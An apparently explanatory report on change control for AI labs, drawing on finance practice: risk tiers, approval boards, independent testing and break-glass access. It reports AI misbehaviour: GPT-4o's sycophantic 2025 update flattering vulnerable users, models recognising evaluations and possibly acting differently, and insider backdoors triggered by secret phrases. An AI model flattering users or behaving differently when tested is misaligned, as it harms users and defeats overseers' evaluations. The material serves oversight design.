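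Under the European guidelines, an outside company that modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Removing a model's refusals takes far less, so it doesn't meet this test. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) adds that the test never applies to the original developer, whose later fine-tuning counts as work on the same model.

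The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as engrossed before signature, adds the computing used for later fine-tuning to the original total. It requires a public report before or at the release of a "substantially modified" version, but leaves each large developer to decide which versions qualify and to describe how it does so.

The European code comes closest to sorting changes by their nature. It gives further training, new tools and more inference computing as examples of changes that can require an updated risk assessment, which the company must finish before releasing the change. These examples would cover the fine-tune, but the requirement applies only if the model's capabilities or behaviour change "materially", and the company makes that judgement first.

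### How classification fails

People who want a change approved have a reason to rate it as low-risk. At VCU, the requester fills in the risk form, and software calculates the risk level from the answers. Stanford University's *Change Impacts and Risks* offers staff a spreadsheet that shows how different answers alter the result. The spreadsheet helps honest staff understand the rating, but it also shows anyone who wants a lower rating which answers to change.

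The obvious remedy is to have someone other than the requester classify the change. The IRS requires different people to initiate and assess a change, and Stanford expects the first approver to check the requester's answers. Random rechecks can catch people who habitually underrate changes, but they are unlikely to catch a single attempt. If the invented lab rechecks 5 percent of its routine changes, it has a 40 percent chance of catching someone who underrates ten of them and a 5 percent chance of catching someone who underrates one.

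Software should therefore set a minimum tier that the requester can't lower, based on facts it can detect, such as that a job will save a copy of a frontier model, that an account is about to gain a permission, or that someone has edited the prompt. Stanford's system does something similar with short-notice changes, which it labels "expedited" without letting the requester choose.

A team can also evade the tiers by splitting a run. Suppose it divides 3 × 10^25 operations into four jobs of 7.5 × 10^24, each starting from the previous job's checkpoint. Each job alone would count as major rather than frontier. If the cluster adds up all the computing since the model's last frontier approval, the second job brings the total to 1.5 × 10^25 and can't start without frontier approval.

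A team could get around that count by training a new model on the old one's answers, since the two would share no checkpoint. The lab should therefore also add up compute by project. Permissions can also accumulate through changes that each look modest. A model might gain the right to read the lab's code in March, edit it in May and release it in July. Reviewers should compare the model's permissions with those at the last full review, as well as with last month's.

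Lists of pre-approved changes tend to grow, because adding an entry saves people work and removing one rarely does. If the invented lab added two templates a month and retired none, its 60 templates would become 180 in five years. Templates also go out of date. Virginia Tech recommends reassessing them from time to time because the systems around them change, but doesn't require it.

An expiry date makes the owner of each template justify keeping it. At an AI lab, a template should also expire when the model it applies to is replaced. It may have been harmless to let last year's model run code on an internal server, but the same procedure could be dangerous with a new model that is much better at hacking.

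## Approval boards and approvals that refuse nothing

Many organisations send major changes to a change advisory board that meets about once a week. Evidence from British financial firms and surveys of software teams suggests these boards often prevent less than their members believe. An AI lab that appoints approvers for its frontier runs is setting up a similar board, but with far fewer decisions to make and much more at stake in each.

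### How a board works

At the subscription company, the change manager would chair the board. The other members might come from IT operations, security, customer support, the database team and finance. TRL's *In use monitoring of AVs Change Control*, which adapts other industries' practice to self-driving vehicles, also assigns each change an owner. The owner is usually the person who wants the change, and attends the meeting to answer questions.

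A day or two before the meeting, the change manager sends out an agenda and the papers for each change: the ticket, the risk score, the test results, the back-out plan and the proposed release time. The meeting often begins with changes that went wrong the week before, and the board then considers the new ones in turn. According to Redline's *CCB process explained*, the manual for a product that runs such boards, the board can approve a request, reject it with reasons, or put it on hold until the owner meets a condition. The owner can edit a rejected request and submit it again. The ticket records the decision, and should also record who took part and the reasons for it.

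The board might spend five minutes on the company's new revenue formula. The database team is moving the database the formula uses on Saturday, so the board shifts the release to Tuesday, and customer support asks for a day's notice. Nobody opens the test results, because the tester has already signed them. The meeting keeps the two changes from clashing, but nobody there checks whether the formula is right.

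### A million changes at British financial firms

The best records on such boards come from *Implementing Technology Change* (2021), a review by Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). It covered more than a million changes that a sample of firms made in 2019. The FCA also looked at 20,000 incidents and questioned the firms, according to Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* (2021).

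Most changes caused no incidents. Pinsent Masons' *New FCA report highlights technology change risk to consumers* gives an incident rate of 1.6 percent for all changes, 3.8 percent for major changes and 1.5 percent for emergency changes. But the incidents that did occur tended to be serious. Changes were the root cause of 7.4 percent of all incidents that affected customers, and 24 percent of those that firms rated highly severe.

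The boards approved more than 90 percent of the major changes they reviewed, and at some firms the board did not reject a single change all year. The FCA wrote that this "raises questions over the effectiveness of CABs as an assurance mechanism", as quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*. It suggested that the boards might work more like "flight control", which keeps two aircraft off the same runway but doesn't inspect their engines.

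Osborne Clarke's *FCA publishes analysis of risks and impact of new technology* (2021) reports that most firms that answered the FCA's questions were confident in their ability to assess and approve major changes. The law firm suspects that they were overconfident, and doubts whether some board members were competent to judge what they approved. HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021) reports that participants in the FCA's workshops had a similar concern and recommended choosing board members more carefully.

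### Two boards with the same approval rate

A rubber-stamp approval is one given without a review that could lead to refusal. A high approval rate is a reason to suspect rubber-stamping but can't prove it, because boards that catch no bad changes can have the same approval and incident rates as boards that catch most of them. Suppose the FCA's boards refused exactly 10 percent of major changes and 3.8 percent of the rest caused incidents. Of every 1,000 submissions, 900 went live and about 34 of those failed. If those 34 were the only bad changes, the boards caught none of them and refused 100 good ones. If all 100 refusals were correct, the boards stopped about three-quarters of the 134 bad changes.

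Two approval boards can refuse the same number of changes and get very different results. In a hypothetical case, each board receives 1,000 changes, of which 50 would fail, and refuses 100. One board picks its refusals at random, while the other bases them on the submitted paperwork.

| | Random board | Careful board |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 90% | 90% |
| Bad changes refused | 5 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
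| Good changes refused | 95 of 950 | 60 of 950 |
| Failures among the 900 approved | 45 | 10 |
| Failure rate after approval | 5% | 1.1% |

The useful figures are the share of bad changes that a board stops (10 percent against 80 percent here) and the share of good changes that it mistakenly refuses (10 percent against about 6 percent). Both are hard to measure because a refused change never goes live, so nobody learns whether it would have failed.

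A board that refuses nothing could still be doing its job. If people know that it reads the test results, they will fix or drop weak changes before the meeting. The FCA's figure for rejections would not count those changes, or any that an owner withdrew after an awkward question.

### What the software surveys found

The other main evidence comes from surveys. DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* (2019) surveyed almost 1,000 people in software and related work. Respondents were 2.6 times more likely to belong to the lowest-performing group if significant changes at their organisation needed approval from a senior manager or an outside body such as a change advisory board. DORA defined performance by how often a team released software, how long a change took to go live, how quickly the team restored service after a failure, and what share of its changes failed. When it tested the failure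 rate separately, it found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes.

Earlier surveys gave similar results. Puppet Labs' *2014 State of DevOps Report*, based on more than 9,200 responses, found that outside approval slowed delivery considerably and had a negligible effect on failed changes. *Accelerate* (2018), by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, draws on the surveys from 2014 to 2017 and concludes that approval by an outside body is "worse than having no change approval process at all" (quoted in Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*).

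Approval can slow a team down. Team Topologies reports that an engineer at Morgan Stanley counted 81 steps to complete the paperwork and approvals for a single line of code. DORA argues that the delay can also cause failures. When approval is slow, teams release their changes in large batches, and if a batch of 40 changes breaks something, it is harder to find the change responsible. DORA says its data supported this explanation.

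However, these surveys are weaker evidence about failures than about speed. DORA's respondents estimated their own failure rates by choosing a band, and the lowest band ran from 0 to 15 percent. The random board, at 5 percent, and the careful board, at 1.1 percent, would both have fallen in that band, as would most of the firms in the FCA's review if their rates were near its averages. In the 2014 survey, the failure rate had no strong correlation with any specific practice, including automated testing. Testing presumably does prevent failures, so the measure was probably too crude to detect which practices help.

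The surveys also recorded whether approval was required, but not how carefully approvers reviewed changes. In DORA's *Survey Questions*, respondents rate how far they agree with statements such as "All significant changes must be approved by a senior manager prior to implementation". A respondent could agree with this whether the manager reads every page or signs everything. If many boards refuse almost nothing, as the FCA found, the surveys have mostly measured the effect of adding a delay.

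Unreliable software could also lead to approval boards, because DORA observes that organisations often respond to failed releases by adding approvals. A survey taken at a single point in time can't show which causes the other. DORA recruited people through mailing lists and social media and asked them to pass the survey on. It acknowledges that the sample probably favours teams familiar with DevOps, an approach in which the people who write software also help to run it. Such teams tend to dislike approval boards. The 3 percent margin of error that DORA quotes would hold only for a random sample.

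Later DORA reports have not settled the question. *Accelerate State of DevOps 2023* (2023) associates faster code reviews with 50 percent higher delivery performance, which again concerns speed. *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) has no chapter on change approval, but it reports that teams which use more AI have less stable software, a finding RedMonk (2025) highlights. If AI raises the share of bad changes, a reviewer who can recognise them becomes more valuable.

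Puppet, which sells automation software, asked about rubber-stamping in the survey for its *2020 State of DevOps Report* (2020). It sorted organisations by how much formal approval and automation they used. Those high in both said that many changes got through without proper consideration and that teams regularly bypassed the process without consequences. They also rated their own change management highest, although they released less often and had more failures. Puppet speculates that people who have put a lot of effort into a procedure, and have the documents to show for it, tend to believe it works. The FCA's confident firms may have made the same mistake.

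Puppet's headline result is less useful. Puppet found that organisations with heavy formal approval were nine times more likely to be inefficient, but its efficiency score gave credit for needing only one approval and waiting less than two weeks. An organisation with several layers of approval would have scored badly by definition.

None of this evidence concerns malicious insiders. The FCA counted incidents and DORA counted changes that degraded a service, but a change that secretly diverts payments or copies a customer list may not degrade the service at all. DORA accepts that no individual should control a process from end to end, and proposes review by a colleague on the same team as a less burdensome way to achieve this. Such review is a weak defence if a dishonest engineer has a friend on the team who is willing to approve the change.

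The findings also apply less to a board that sees only a few dangerous changes. Study Notes' *Chapter 7*, a summary of *Accelerate*, reports that outside approval of every change was associated with worse performance, while peer review or no approval at all was associated with better performance. Requiring approval only for high-risk changes had no significant correlation with performance. DORA would have boards stop approving routine changes and weigh major business decisions instead, such as whether getting a product to market sooner justifies the risk. Launching a frontier training run is a decision of this kind.

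### What to measure instead

A board can learn much more about itself if it records what happened to every submission, including those that never reached a vote.

| Measure | What suggests rubber-stamping | Why the figure can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | None over many decisions | Owners may fix or drop weak changes first |
| Withdrawals after questions | None | Owners also withdraw changes for business reasons |
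| Conditions imposed | None, or the same stock phrase each time | Reviewers can impose trivial conditions to look busy |
| Review time | A few minutes, however long the papers | An open document isn't necessarily a read one |
| Failures after approval | No fewer than among similar changes that skipped review | Boards usually get the harder changes |
| Planted faults caught | Few | Planted faults may be easier to spot than real ones |

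Review time is the easiest of these to collect, and it can show that a review wasn't serious, though not that it was. The hospital board that had 30 minutes for 10 to 20 requests could spend only a minute and a half to three minutes on each, which is too little time to check a test report.

Planted faults are the most direct test. Someone outside the board submits changes with known faults and keeps a list of them, and software prevents those changes from going live whatever the board decides. The test measures the share of bad changes the board stops, a figure missing from ordinary records. A few planted faults are enough. With five, the careful board would have a 94 percent chance of catching at least three, while the random board would have less than a 1 percent chance. The planted faults should include some that only a dishonest person would submit, such as an access list with an unexplained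 name on it, because a board that is good at finding mistakes may never have practised looking for deceit.

Planting faults might also keep reviewers alert. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers look for objects in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the objects when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one in a hundred did. A reviewer who has approved 200 sound changes in a row also has little reason to expect a fault in the next, although reading a test report isn't the same as scanning a picture.

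### Five decisions a year

The three people who approve frontier runs at the invented lab make five launch decisions a year, so they would need 200 years to reach the 1,000 decisions in the example above.

The approval rate of a lab board that reviews only five proposed runs a year is almost meaningless. Suppose one proposed run in ten has a flaw serious enough to justify refusal. In 59 percent of years, none of the five would have such a flaw, and a board that catches every serious flaw would approve them all. Even over three years, there is a 21 percent chance that this board would refuse nothing. Outsiders who see a lab approve 15 runs in a row should ask to see how it made those decisions, but they can't infer from the number alone that the board isn't really reviewing the runs.

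The pressure to approve is also greater than at a bank's weekly meeting. If each chip costs $2 an hour, delaying the imaginary 20,000-chip run by a week wastes about $6.7 million in idle hardware. Everyone can see that cost and who caused it, but nobody will ever know if the refusal prevented a disaster. The lab can reduce the pressure by keeping other approved work ready to run on the same chips, so that a refusal still delays the product but doesn't leave the cluster idle.

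A lab could test its approval process by planting small faults in the papers for real runs. A wholly fake proposal wouldn't fool anyone at a lab where everybody knows which large runs are coming. An internal auditor might remove a hacking test from the results, change one dataset's hash so that it no longer matches the evaluators' report, and add a stranger to the list of people with access to the weights. With five runs a year, three faults per run would give 15 tests. The auditor would have to correct the papers before the final signature, and the cluster should accept only the corrected configuration, or the exercise could cause an accident.

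These tests would show whether approvers read the papers, but not whether they would refuse a run the whole company was waiting for, because correcting a planted fault doesn't delay a launch.

The lab can make it easier for approvers to refuse by writing the approval criteria before anyone has seen results. For example, the approvers might agree in January that no run may start without a completed security test of the weight storage. In June, an approver who wants to stop a run only has to point to the rule, and anyone who wants to continue has to argue for changing it. Software can enforce the simplest criteria. DORA suggests similar automatic checks for ordinary code, which block a change above a set cost even after a colleague has approved it.

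Written criteria cover only the dangers somebody thought of. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in 2025 although some testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, and numerical thresholds seldom capture that kind of doubt. The criteria should therefore be minimum conditions, and approvers should be free to refuse a run that meets all of them. The lab should also keep every old version of the criteria, since a team under pressure may find it easier to raise a limit than to cancel a run.

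The invented lab already treats a missed deadline as a refusal, and the same default should apply when approvers are divided. If two approve and the third is still waiting for an answer about the training data, the run doesn't start. The rule also stops a dishonest requester from getting approval by withholding information until the deadline passes. It doesn't stop approvers from signing promptly without reading, and it may encourage them to, because an approver who does nothing now gets blamed for the delay.

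Requiring approvers to record their reasons is a better remedy for careless signing, if they must cite particular evidence. "Approved because the second checkpoint scored 22 percent on the hacking tests, within the forecast" shows that the approver looked at the results and gives a later reader something to check, whereas "Reviewed and approved" could be written about any run.

Some experiments support holding people to account in this way. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick studied automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated aid over one's own observation. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), volunteers monitored a simulated flight. When the automated aid failed to give a warning, volunteers who had it missed far more events than those working without one. Their *Accountability and automation bias* (2000) found that volunteers made fewer such errors if they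 had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. A lab's approvers face the same temptation when a screen shows that every automated test has passed. However, these laboratory tasks lasted minutes, and the volunteers were under no pressure to launch a product.

Before each launch decision, each of the three approvers could also separately write down a forecast of the model's scores on ten tests. With five runs a year, the lab would have 150 forecasts to compare with the results. These would give much less information than 150 separate decisions, because errors in forecasts for the same model tend to be correlated. But the lab could easily notice an approver who always copies the research team's forecast, or one who signs despite an alarming private estimate.

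Of the remedies, appointing a dissenter has the most doubtful support. OpenAI's training guidelines and the invented lab both require a dissenting report. But in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001), Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that someone assigned to argue against a group stimulated fewer and poorer ideas than someone who really disagreed. Colleagues can discount an objection when they know someone was required to make it.

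The lab should therefore look first for someone who has real doubts about the run, and assign someone to dissent only if nobody has any. The separate forecasts can help, because they reveal disagreement before the most senior person has spoken. The lab should also track how often a dissenting report leads to a new test, a tighter limit or a delay. If ten reports in a row change nothing, either the runs were unusually well prepared or the approvers have learned to ignore the dissenter. An outsider should read the replies to those reports to find out which.

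## Testing by someone other than the developer

People who approve a change rarely examine it themselves. They rely on a test report, which can mislead them if the tests left something out or covered a different version. Finance departments have fairly settled methods of preventing both problems. AI labs can copy some of these methods, but a model is harder to test than an accounting program, and much harder to retest after a small change.

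### Test plans and expected results

At the subscription company, the tester writes down the correct answers before running the new revenue program.

| Test | Expected result | What a wrong answer would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Fifteen months for $1,200 | $80 a month | The new formula is wrong |
| Fourteen months for $1,200 | $85.71 for thirteen months, then $85.77 | The rounding loses money |
| Twelve months for $1,200, none free | $100 a month, as before | The change broke ordinary contracts |
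| Customer's invoice | $1,200, as before | The change affected billing |

Someone who saw the program's output first could easily accept $85.71 for all fourteen months, because it looks right in any single month.

The tests of ordinary contracts and invoices are regression tests, which check that a change hasn't broken something that used to work. Companies keep them and rerun them after later changes. Stanford University IT advises leaving at least one to two weeks for them at the end of acceptance testing, when a system's future users try it out. Users often ask for changes at that stage, and each one can break something that already passed.

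The business owner decides whether to accept the program. A program can match its specification and still be wrong if whoever wrote the specification misunderstood the contracts, and the finance director is more likely to notice this than a programmer. At Stanford, business and IT sponsors must both approve the release criteria, and they can't waive the more serious open bugs.

Auditors and regulators also look at who does the testing. GAO lists quality assurance testing among the duties that may conflict with programming. The University of Toledo's audit checklist covers whether the testers are independent of the staff who implement the change. The Kansas Office of the State Bank Commissioner's *IT Development and Acquisition* includes the independence of quality assurance among the things examiners assess at a bank. Programmers tend to test the cases they thought of while writing the program,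 so they are likely to miss others.

### Matching the tested version to the released one

The tester works on a separate copy of the system, so somebody has to show that the live program is the one that passed. The simplest way is to put the tested program's hash in the test report and compare it with the live program's hash. The PCAOB mentions reports of compilation dates, which show when someone last built each live program from its source code. If testing ended on June 3 and the live program dates from June 5, the tests covered a different build. A date is weaker evidence than a hash because an administrator may be able to alter it.

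Neither check covers the data a program reads. If somebody changed the rate table, the lender's interest program would keep the same hash and date, so the company also has to record or lock such tables.

The PCAOB applies the same reasoning when it lets auditors rely on an earlier year's test of an unchanged program if the company's general IT controls still work. It calls this strategy benchmarking, and the earlier test sets the baseline. How much evidence the auditor needs that the program is unchanged depends partly on how strong the change controls are.

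Benchmarking works best when the auditor can tie a control to a particular program, the program seldom changes, and the compilation report is reliable. Purchased software is especially suitable if the vendor doesn't let customers see or edit the source code.

The PCAOB doesn't specify how long a baseline lasts, but it expects auditors to test again eventually. In deciding when, they should consider how serious an error would be and whether the business around the program has changed. In the PCAOB's example, a control designed for positive amounts stops working once credits, which are negative, appear in the file. Similarly, if the subscription company started selling open-ended subscriptions, its formula would have no number of months to divide by, even though nobody had changed the program.

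### What carries over to a model

A lab can hash a model's weights as easily as a company can hash a program, to check that the version released is the version tested. A match proves less for a model because the weights are only part of the product. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports test results for two products with identical weights, but Fable has additional safeguards that block some work in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic also found that the safety instructions in its chat service's system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests, so a test with that prompt may reveal little about how the model behaves for a business that uses a different one. The hash in a lab's test report should cover the prompt, tools, permissions, filters and reasoning settings as well as the weights.

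These surroundings can change quickly. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and revised it two days later, partly because the company had changed how its safeguards on frontier language-model development behaved.

Benchmarking also assumes that an automated control does the same thing every time. A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so its testers have to estimate a failure rate. If a model passes all 1,000 randomly chosen test prompts, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.3 percent. At 10 million similar requests a day, that would be 30,000 failures.

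Retraining causes a more serious problem. A programmer can often show that an edit to the invoice layout can't affect the revenue calculation, because the two parts of the program share no code. Retraining, however, changes numbers that the model uses for many kinds of answers. Nobody can yet work out in advance which behaviours a short fine-tune will leave unchanged, so the lab has to test for them.

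Labs rely partly on earlier evaluations of other models. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) based its risk assessment partly on the model being no more capable overall than Fable 5, which Anthropic had judged to pose very low alignment risk (the danger that a model acts against its developers' intentions). Anthropic also tested Opus 5 itself. It had used similar reasoning for Claude Sonnet 5, giving it cybersecurity safeguards like those on models that were more capable than Sonnet 5 but much less capable than Anthropic's strongest model.

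Relying on an earlier evaluation is looser than benchmarking, which requires the program being audited to be unchanged. It also means one mistaken assessment can affect several others. By September, Anthropic had raised its general assessment of alignment risk from very low to low after incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. An evaluation that relies on an earlier one should name it, so that staff can find every conclusion that needs review.

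A sensible rule for a lab is that an evaluation lapses when anything its result could depend on has changed.

| Alteration | Evaluations that lapse | Evaluations that can stand |
|---|---|---|
| Any further training | All tests of capability and behaviour | Security tests of the weight storage |
| New wording in the system prompt | Behaviour tests with the old prompt | Dangerous-capability tests that didn't use the prompt |
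| New tool or permission | Tests of what the model can do and how people could misuse it | The same tests, for users who don't get the tool |
| Changed filter or other safeguard | Misuse tests with safeguards on | Capability tests with safeguards off |
| More computing per answer | Capability and behaviour tests at the old setting | The same tests, for users who stay on that setting |
| New kind of user or use | Tests whose cases don't resemble the new use | Tests of other uses |
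| Newly discovered way around a safeguard | Misuse tests with that safeguard on | Capability tests with safeguards off |

Renewing a lapsed evaluation need not take months. If only the date in a system prompt has changed, the lab could rerun its automated tests the same day. After a short fine-tune, it could run the automated tests first and repeat the slower human tests only if a score had moved. This saves a lot of time, but it would miss a change in any behaviour that the automated tests don't measure.

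### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a failure of this kind. GPT-4o was then one of the main models behind ChatGPT, and OpenAI updated it every few months. For each update, OpenAI tested many small adjustments to the model's training separately, combined them into one model, and evaluated the result.

The April update included changes to how the model used feedback from users, remembered earlier conversations and drew on fresher data. One change added a reward signal, a score that training pushes the model to increase, based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive agreement with users).

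In OpenAI's review process, staff ran fixed sets of questions on mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Safety evaluations, which could block a launch, mostly covered harm by malicious users, though OpenAI also tested answers on subjects such as suicide and health. Experienced model designers talked with the model at length, in what OpenAI informally called "vibe checks". Finally, a small number of users tried the new version in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions.

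The scores were generally good, and the users seemed to like the model. Some of the expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy in their hands-on testing, and some were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while and had researchers working on related problems, but it had no deployment evaluation that measured sycophancy.

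OpenAI's numbers were favourable, but its testers were uneasy. The company launched the model because the users who had tried it liked it, and later wrote that this "was the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a user who said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

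OpenAI promised to explicitly approve the model's behaviour before each launch. Problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality could block a release even if the only evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B test looked good. OpenAI would also add sycophancy evaluations, give hands-on testing more weight, improve its other tests, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. It would announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations. Three months later, Georgetown Law wrote that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them.

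### Which control failed

The update went through review, so requiring a review would have made no difference. One failure was that the test plan had no evaluation for sycophancy. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, already prohibited sycophancy, so a tester who checked which evaluation covered each requirement in it would have found the gap. OpenAI could have started with the public sets of sycophancy questions that Georgetown Law points to.

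But a sycophancy test alone might not have stopped the launch. OpenAI used its evaluations of hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block releases, and it could have treated a poor sycophancy score the same way. The more serious failure was in how OpenAI had designed the acceptance decision, in which a bad result on a misuse test could stop a launch but doubts about the model's own conduct were just one consideration among several.

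The A/B test was also weaker evidence than it seemed. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and the update had trained the model partly to earn those ratings, so the result was likely to be favourable whether or not the model had improved. In finance, this would be like letting programmers write the expected results for tests of their own code.

In its account, OpenAI doesn't name the people who approved the release or explain whether they also worked on the update. Georgetown Law lists who authorised the release among the questions still open. There is no sign of insider misconduct. The back-out plan did work, because OpenAI still had the old version and could restore it in a day.

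### What tests before release can miss

An ordinary accounting program behaves the same way in a test as in normal use unless somebody has written it to do otherwise. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software written to recognise an emissions test and reduce pollution until the test ended. A language model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, which means that, given one transcript of each kind, it would rate the evaluation as more test-like about 89 percent of the time. In each company's family of models, the newest did best. The study measured whether models can spot a test when asked, not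 whether they do so unprompted.

Some models mention unprompted that they suspect they are being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 guessed which test it was taking during BrowseComp, a test of web research, and that Claude Opus 4.7 voiced suspicions of being tested in about 9 percent of transcripts in one alignment evaluation. The 9 percent is a minimum for how often Opus 4.7 suspected a test, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

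The evidence is mixed on how much a model's awareness of being tested changes what it does. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which adding or removing thoughts about being in a test changed how often models took covert actions, and a study of models with public weights in which similar edits had at most small effects on their answers. Until researchers settle this, approvers should treat a clean result as weaker evidence when the model probably knew it was in a test.

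Models are less likely to suspect a test when it is more realistic. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes a method in which the new model continues the openings of real conversations, with identifying details removed. Models tested this way suspected a test about as often as they did in normal use. However, the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, points out that some suspicion may be unavoidable. Many of the worst risks arise only in high-stakes jobs that nobody yet gives to models, so a model has good reason to doubt that such a job is real.

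Another limit is that evaluators may not have had the final model. Anthropic says that the results in its Fable 5.1 card come from final snapshots unless it specifies otherwise, and that it ran most of the evaluations itself. Outside evaluators test "different iterations", which may be versions trained to refuse harmful requests, versions without that training, or both. A version that doesn't refuse is useful for measuring capabilities, but only a test of the released version, with its safeguards on, can show how that version behaves. Tests of earlier checkpoints are useful as warnings, but they are out of date once training continues.

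Evaluators may also run short of time. Georgetown Law cites a Financial Times report from April 2025 that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources it spent on safety testing. The report appeared two weeks before the GPT-4o update, but OpenAI didn't blame a lack of time in its account of the update, and another month of the same tests would probably have missed the sycophancy too. Time matters more when evaluators have found something odd and need to investigate it. A lab should count the evaluation period from when it freezes the final version, because otherwise late changes use up the evaluators' time.

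### What independence takes

The PCAOB tells auditors to consider the competence and objectivity of anyone whose work they want to use, and not to use that work if either is low. At an AI lab, the same rule would rule out testing by an expert on the project team or by an outsider who doesn't understand the model.

At the invented lab, the head of evaluation should not report to the executive who runs research or product launches, and that executive should have no say in the evaluators' pay or promotion. The evaluators should choose their own tests and keep some of them secret from the people who train the model. Otherwise the training team could raise the scores without improving the model, even by accident. Outside assessors can add to this work, but they usually arrive late and see less than the lab's own evaluators.

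The evaluators also need the final weights with the prompt, tools and safeguards that users will get, and a version without safeguards. They should calculate the configuration's hash themselves and put it in their report. The release software should block any configuration with a different hash. This prevents an engineer from releasing the wrong checkpoint by mistake and an insider from swapping the model after the tests.

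As with a poisoned dataset, a matching hash does not protect against an insider who has trained the model to misbehave only when it sees a secret phrase. Even excellent evaluators are unlikely to guess the phrase, so the lab has to rely mainly on its controls over training data and code to prevent such training.

Finally, the head of evaluation needs the power to stop a release, even over a concern that no existing test can measure. The power could be temporary, such as a five-business-day hold in which the evaluators must turn the concern into a test. In April 2025, such a hold would have given OpenAI's testers time to work out what felt off about GPT-4o and try it on a set of sycophancy questions.

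## Emergency changes and break-glass access

Testing and approval take time, and some faults do more damage the longer they go unfixed. Without a shorter process for emergency changes, staff would have to either follow the full procedure during an outage or bypass it, and many would bypass it without recording what they had done.

In an emergency change, a few people approve the change quickly, and most of the testing, paperwork and review comes afterwards. Break-glass access, named after fire alarms behind glass, is emergency permission to bypass a normal technical control. If two managers approve a release at midnight, the company can make that emergency change with its ordinary tools. It needs break-glass access if the release software has failed, or if the only person awake who can fix the fault normally has no permission to access the system.

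### A billing fault at 2 a.m.

Suppose the subscription company's billing program starts charging customers twice at 2 a.m. The engineer on call declares an incident, which creates a numbered record with a start time. The record ties each use of the fast route to an event that other people can check, so someone who only wanted to skip the queue would have to make up an incident.

The engineer then needs approval. Older versions of ITIL assign this decision to an emergency change advisory board, a few members of the ordinary board who can meet at short notice. The IRS's *Change Management Process* (2026), which follows the current version, assigns it to an Emergency Change Authority, who can authorise a change outside the usual sequence of reviews. At the subscription company, the finance and IT managers on duty could approve the change. They have to decide whether the fault is serious enough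 to justify skipping the tests, and whether the proposed fix could make things worse.

Once they approve, the software gives the engineer access to the billing system for four hours. The engineer installs a fix that ignores a second charge for the same amount on the same day. The system logs every command and removes the access automatically at 6 a.m. FISCAM warns that emergency changes often involve tools with much broader access than anyone normally needs, so organisations should control that access strictly and review its use promptly.

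Under FISCAM's control CM.02.02.01, emergency changes go through the same review, testing and approval as scheduled ones "shortly after" they go live. In this case, the tester finds that the fix also blocks customers who did buy two subscriptions in one day, and the programmer writes a better version. Staff also update the record of how the system should be configured, because otherwise the next routine release could overwrite the fix and bring back the double charges.

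GAO doesn't define "shortly after" in days, so each organisation must set its own limit. The invented AI lab could require a complete record by the end of the next business day, and the tests and review within five business days. FISCAM also describes managers or security administrators periodically checking the logs for emergency changes that were never tested or never got final approval.

### How Google limits emergency access

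Software can enforce much of this. At Google, as of June 2024, engineers who maintain a service with these controls have no standing power over it. They can request temporary access, which usually lasts less than a day, but they must give a reason and get another authorised person's approval. For sufficiently sensitive services, the reason must cite an ongoing emergency. For the most critical services, nobody can act alone even in an emergency, and a security team audits every grant of access.

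The one exception is for a failure in which the approval system locks everyone out, so nobody can approve the repair. For this case, Google keeps some access keys offline on tamper-resistant hardware. One person can use them alone, and the whole session is recorded.

Engineers can override Google's block on unreviewed code in an emergency, but they must submit a justification, and Google logs a reference to a snapshot of the code. Google also checks running jobs daily for any started this way, so an emergency program can't become permanent unnoticed.

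*Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Barrett, Joyner and other Google engineers, recommends giving very few people break-glass access and regularly testing that it works. At Google, teams usually review their own break-glass use, for example at a weekly meeting. Teammates know the work well enough to notice a colleague who keeps opening something the job doesn't require. A central team looks for signs of an outside attacker, which may be visible only across several teams.

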